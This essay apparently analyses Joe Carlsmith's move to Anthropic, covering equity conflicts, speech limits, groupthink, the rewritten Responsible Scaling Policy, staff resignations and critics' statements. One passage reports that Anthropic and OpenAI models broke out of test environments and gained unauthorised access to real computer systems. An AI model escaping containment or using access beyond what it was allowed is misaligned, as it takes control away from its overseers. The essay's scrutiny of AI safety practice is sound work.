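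One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The commenter thought Carlsmith's answers were much weaker than the objections, and accused him of ignoring an obvious option, which was to oppose the company openly by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another reader sided with Carlsmith and replied that he and the critic simply weighed the objections and responses differently. At one count, 16 readers had disagreed with the critic's comment and 3 had agreed, though some may have disliked the suggestion that Carlsmith was rationalising an immoral decision. Carlsmith's post also had more disagreement than agreement, by 6 to 3.

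The reply is fair, since someone can have many good objections to a job and still have a better reason to take it. Carlsmith also discusses whether safety-minded people in general should pursue restraint from outside the labs. But he kept his reasoning private on the critic's best point, which is whether he in particular, a well-known writer who was then independent of the labs, could have done more as an opponent.

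Carlsmith worries that Anthropic is absorbing too many safety researchers, a concern one person also raised with Hubinger. The dangers he lists include groupthink, reluctance to criticise Anthropic, and too many people depending on one company's good behaviour. He accepts that his joining adds to the problem, but he thinks the spec job is notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere and that having many like-minded colleagues has some benefits.

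Karnofsky suggests that out of every ten highly talented people focused on safety, eight or nine should join the company they consider most responsible, and one or two should go where safety staff are scarce. If most of them went to the worst companies, being careful would no longer help a company recruit. He also says that when a company's safety staff leave, it moves capabilities staff into their jobs. A safety researcher who joins a careless company may therefore just free somebody to go back to capabilities work. Karnofsky's wife runs the company he considers most responsible, so his advice would send most of the talent there if applicants agree with him.

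### Does Anthropic do unusual good?

Carlsmith's argument for Anthropic depends on the company being unusually willing to do the right thing, but its record was already mixed when he joined. Some early investors apparently believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but it later did so. Carlsmith thinks its early reluctance was genuine, because it took costly steps to hold back. He distinguishes giving up a sincere policy from breaking a promise, which he says would be a reason to doubt Anthropic's other safety commitments. For someone deciding whether to join, the distinction matters less than he suggests, because the restraint didn't last in either case.

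Three months after his post, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its May 2025 version, was described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

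Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't yet make a strong case that its own is safe. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

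Its main argument for the change is that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added some practical reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that the risk is low. But the results aren't strong enough to convince anyone else that the risk is high.
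- **Politics.** Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Safeguards beyond one company.** Some of the strictest ones may be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argued that the old rules were distorting Anthropic's judgement. Finding that a model had crossed certain lines would have obliged the company to stop or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He never regarded the policy as an unbreakable promise to pause, but he concedes that it was easy to get that impression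 and that Anthropic was responsible. He also doubts that such a policy will make any frontier company slow down much unilaterally.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described version 3 of the policy as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals instead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, though it says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

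Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, and it may well be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But any competitor could reason the same way. If Anthropic won't promise to stop while others race, most of the unusual good it does has to come from things that barely hurt its business. Carlsmith had half expected this, and said in a footnote that he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing good at crippling cost to its business.

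There is better evidence for the less demanding measures. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. It also says the old policy led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it fits Karnofsky's theory that competitors copy measures that don't demand too much of them, though they can presumably copy a weaker commitment just as easily.

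### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, rather than on safety. He had considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI. His role was close to that of the typical employee in the invented example, who makes the company better at everything it does. If Anthropic does net harm, his work there probably did too. A safety researcher could agree with nearly everything he said and still have a reason to stay.

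*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted Coxon's posts. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thought trying to solve alignment at such speed required extraordinary confidence that there was no better way, and he believed there was one. In his view, incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

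Coxon and Karnofsky disagree about whether other companies would slow down. In 2025 Karnofsky said that if everyone in AI suddenly admitted what they thought, almost nothing would change. A year later a great many people in AI had publicly asked for a slowdown, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August before resuming under tighter controls. Karnofsky's claim now looks somewhat weaker, but he was thinking of people like Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and developers in China, and a two-week pause at OpenAI is poor evidence of what they would do.

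Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed the broad commitment to stop. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that the company had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. That summer, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

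### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". On 19 November Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signers by 24 November.

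The signers don't agree about much else. They include Nate Soares, the president of Hubinger's former employer MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies as the accelerationist Beff Jezos. Some run AI companies. The word "quietly" is also unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better fits some earlier edits. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic had narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer covered employees with access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

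Anthropic answered Coxon by saying it has always been open about the danger, but that doesn't help much, because the signers object that it warns of the danger and races anyway. Carlsmith could accept most of their complaint and still keep his job, because he compared a world with Anthropic to a world without it. A company can fall well short of how it presents itself and still be better than whatever would replace it.

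The charge about courting employees is harder for Carlsmith to answer. People like him and Hubinger lend Anthropic credibility, and if that helps it raise money and recruit, each of them may strengthen the company by much more than one employee's work would. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to make clear how limited his endorsement was, but most investors and customers will probably hear only that he took the job.

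## Staying independent after joining

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith also worried about how the job might affect him, and he discussed four ways a lab can compromise a safety researcher. The researcher may have a financial stake in the company, be unable to speak freely, adopt their colleagues' views, and improve the company's reputation by working there. A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others, though people often treat them as a single problem. For example, refusing shares wouldn't lift limits on what a researcher can say or stop them from adopting their colleagues' views.

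### Money

Labs pay staff partly in shares or options, so an employee who argues for delaying a launch may lose money if the delay lowers the company's value. Carlsmith's safeguard was to keep his lifestyle and financial commitments modest enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. That protects him from needing the money, but wanting it could still influence him.

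A LessWrong commenter, whom Carlsmith addressed as Adam, asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking any equity. Adam thought that anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum if they found that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally they would also sell their other AI stocks, but Adam considered shares in their employer a much bigger problem because staff have far more influence over the value of those shares.

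An Anthropic employee with equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions, and that the good they could do with the money was worth the conflict of interest. They weren't sure they had ever thought about their shares while pushing internally for something that would cost the company money. They believed that friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distorted their judgement far more. Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to be suspicious, and admitted having no proof that would convince them.

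Someone else suggested that anyone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was wrong for the job. The best answer in the thread was that people are still so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious when humanity's survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Equity could do harm by swaying a few close decisions, such as whether a test result is worrying enough to delay a release, even if nobody knowingly traded human survival for shares.

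Giving the money away helps less than one might expect. An employee in the thread, apparently the same one, had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, the most that Anthropic would match. Anthropic matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter.

Suppose an early employee holds shares worth $1 million and pledges half. With the match, charities would receive $2 million. If the share price halves and the match shrinks with it, the employee loses $250,000 instead of the $500,000 they would have lost without the pledge, but the charities lose $1 million, so an altruistic employee still has a strong reason to want the company to prosper. The employee in the thread accepted this but said their own pledge barely added to that reason, because colleagues hold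 vastly more equity and want to fund much the same causes.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, though people can also go easy on an employer to protect a salary. But he wanted the money, partly to donate and partly for security, freedom to change careers, his own projects and his family. He said he would accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with friends and colleagues, and give it up later if his role or the wider situation changed. His answer is unusually frank, but if he stays, he will probably have more money at stake when he makes that decision.

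He also listed four possible policies and was unsure which to favour:

| Policy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nobody in equity | Covers the leaders, who hold the most shares and make the biggest decisions | A company that did this alone would need far more cash and might lose recruits |
| Pay safety staff in cash, at the same total value | They lose nothing directly when a launch slips, and safety work still pays as well as capabilities work | Leaders keep their shares, and safety staff may still fear for their salaries |
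| Pay safety staff substantially less | Gives them less to lose by objecting or leaving | Researchers who care about both safety and money will choose capabilities work |
| Press safety staff to give up equity voluntarily | The company doesn't have to change anything | The most conscientious people take a very large pay cut and others ignore the pressure |

Paying safety staff the same total value in cash looks like the best of these options for making their evaluations trustworthy. It would also make them more credible to the public. One commenter pointed out that many people already think talk of extinction is good for business. But the commenter thought it might be more persuasive inside the company to say that a delay would cost everyone in the room money, including the speaker.

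The equity question has become more pressing since that exchange, when the employee with the pledge had not yet been able to sell any shares. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates Anthropic's filing for a public offering to late October 2026. The sale followed in November, so staff can now see the market price of their shares every day. Amodei was reportedly already concerned in August that new hires weren't there for the mission, according to *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026).

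### What employees can say

Carlsmith wrote a great deal in public before he joined Anthropic, so he settled the terms for continuing to do so in advance. Anthropic has to approve any public writing specifically about his work there, such as his work on the model spec. He can write freely on everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that Anthropic's communications staff have not approved what he says. He also planned to keep those staff informally updated about his writing on AI.

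He still expected some trouble, because he would know confidential things, have less time, and feel social pressure that no agreement covers. Readers would also treat his views differently, which might tempt him to say nothing. The terms also give Anthropic a veto over the subject of how well its own methods work, where his inside knowledge would be most useful to the public.

Earlier secret agreements show why it helps to publish such terms. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After the report OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements.

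Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements too. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* calls this bad in a footnote, and adds that the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Carlsmith also thought that a comment co-founder Sam McCandlish made on Anthropic's behalf was misleading, and McCandlish later clarified it. Secret agreements are especially harmful because outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who says nothing is content or barred from criticizing the company.

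Carlsmith's writing since joining suggests that he still has a good deal of freedom. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a long essay he had posted by March 2026, he argued that if a company's AI poses a real risk of killing everyone, it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards. He wanted the company's safety case to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power, which he said was vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

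He also questioned the common assumption that rivals will race whatever the other side does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is holding back. Each country may want to hold back as long as the other does, and a country that assumes its rival will race can cause the race. He admitted that some developers may not believe in the danger and would rush anyway.

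In a notice at the top of his essay, Carlsmith names his employer and says he speaks only for himself. The notice doesn't mention shares, or whether the communications staff knew of the essay beforehand. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, a short profile, also describes him as working on Claude's constitution while writing independently. But he doesn't appear to have published any account of how the terms have worked in practice, and readers can't tell from his essays what he decided not to write.

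Other staff have spoken anonymously. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be made safe enough to release. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

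Hubinger had written in September, under his own name, that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, but he was quoting an essay by Amodei that made a similar case. Anthropic's staff can evidently call the technology dangerous in public, since Amodei does too. The people who complained about executives withheld their names, perhaps only because they were describing confidential models, and two dozen sources can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Still, readers who rely on signed statements will probably learn much more about employees' concerns with the technology than about their complaints about executives.

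### Coming to think like the company

An employee who is free to speak may still gradually lose the opinions that made them worth listening to. Carlsmith thought that a company could be an echo chamber and that people tend to absorb the views around them. He had published many of his main views before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. Readers can use his earlier writing to check whether he has changed his mind, but they can't tell from it whether he learned something or just absorbed his colleagues' views. He declined to promise that he would never move closer to those views, which is reasonable for someone who joined partly to learn.

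He had heard complaints that Anthropic suffers from groupthink and overestimates how far it will put safety before profit, and that its leaders are partly to blame. He planned to judge this once he saw the culture up close, though groupthink would be hardest for him to notice there. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post says these have established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company.

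Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and came to lead a team building internal research infrastructure. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November 2026, he wrote that until he left, he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of" his own motivated reasoning.

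Zarkesh's explanation is more specific than groupthink. Anthropic's staff have a standing reason to think badly of OpenAI, because the better they think of it, the weaker their company's case for staying ahead of it becomes. Staff who see themselves as altruists also find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh doesn't accuse them of bad faith, and he still believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He also praises the company's recent sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run.

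凤凰网, relaying a Business Insider article, reports that Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a hive mind while he still worked there, but didn't realise then that its distrust of other companies might be turning important partners into enemies. Carlsmith's plan relies partly on noticing such things, and Zarkesh's experience suggests that someone can notice the general problem and still miss how it affects their own beliefs.

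But this is one person's memory of his own reasoning. People who leave a company have a motive to regard their old views as biased, and people who stay have the opposite motive. Over the next three months, Zarkesh also had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, who may have influenced him as much as his colleagues once did. He didn't work on safety, and he says that few people leave Anthropic. Those who left and still think they reasoned well there have less reason to write an open letter.

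A second account, from another former employee, Ivan Vendrov, is even harder to generalise from. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at the company three years earlier and that he now sees throughout the San Francisco Bay Area. If he is right, staff can't escape it just by changing employers. To find out how common such drift is, someone would have to record people's views before they join, ask again a few years later, and compare them with similar people who turned down offers.

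So far Carlsmith has shown little outward sign that his views have drifted on slowing down for safety, the question where drift would matter most. In his essay on restraint, he still supports slowing down when safety requires it, much as he did in his 2025 post. But he had been at Anthropic for only a few months when he published the essay.

### What the hire tells other people

A researcher whose opinions don't change after joining still lends the company credibility, as Hubinger did. Carlsmith guarded against this by stating the limits of his endorsement. He felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', but he did not endorse everything it had done. He thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there, and that he might push harder for regulation. He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose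 such a risk on everyone alive.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum still felt good about Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, writing that he seemed exceptionally thoughtful and altruistic. This is a judgement of his character, so a list of disagreements with Anthropic will do little to change it.

The statement also goes out of date, as it did when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Carlsmith had said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company's conduct or to speak out each time he disagreed with it. That is a sensible way to keep a job and get work done, but readers can't tell from his silence about a later decision whether he approves of it.

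### When he would leave

Carlsmith writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he will treat it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants. If he concludes that working there is a mistake, he hopes simply to admit that he messed up, and leave. He considers himself more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere than because of the ethics of working at an AI company.

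An outsider could hardly tell whether either condition had been met. Anyone can count his essays, but only he knows which ones he wanted to write and didn't. The other condition depends entirely on his own conclusion, which money and colleagues may by then have influenced. If he stays, it could be because the job is going well or because he has come to see it as his colleagues do.

Carlsmith could have named events that would make him reconsider and that other people can observe, such as Anthropic releasing a model against the written advice of its own stress-testing team, or refusing to let him publish a criticism of Claude's constitution. Even a date would have helped, but he didn't set one. Carlini's one-year commitment gave him a set time to reconsider.
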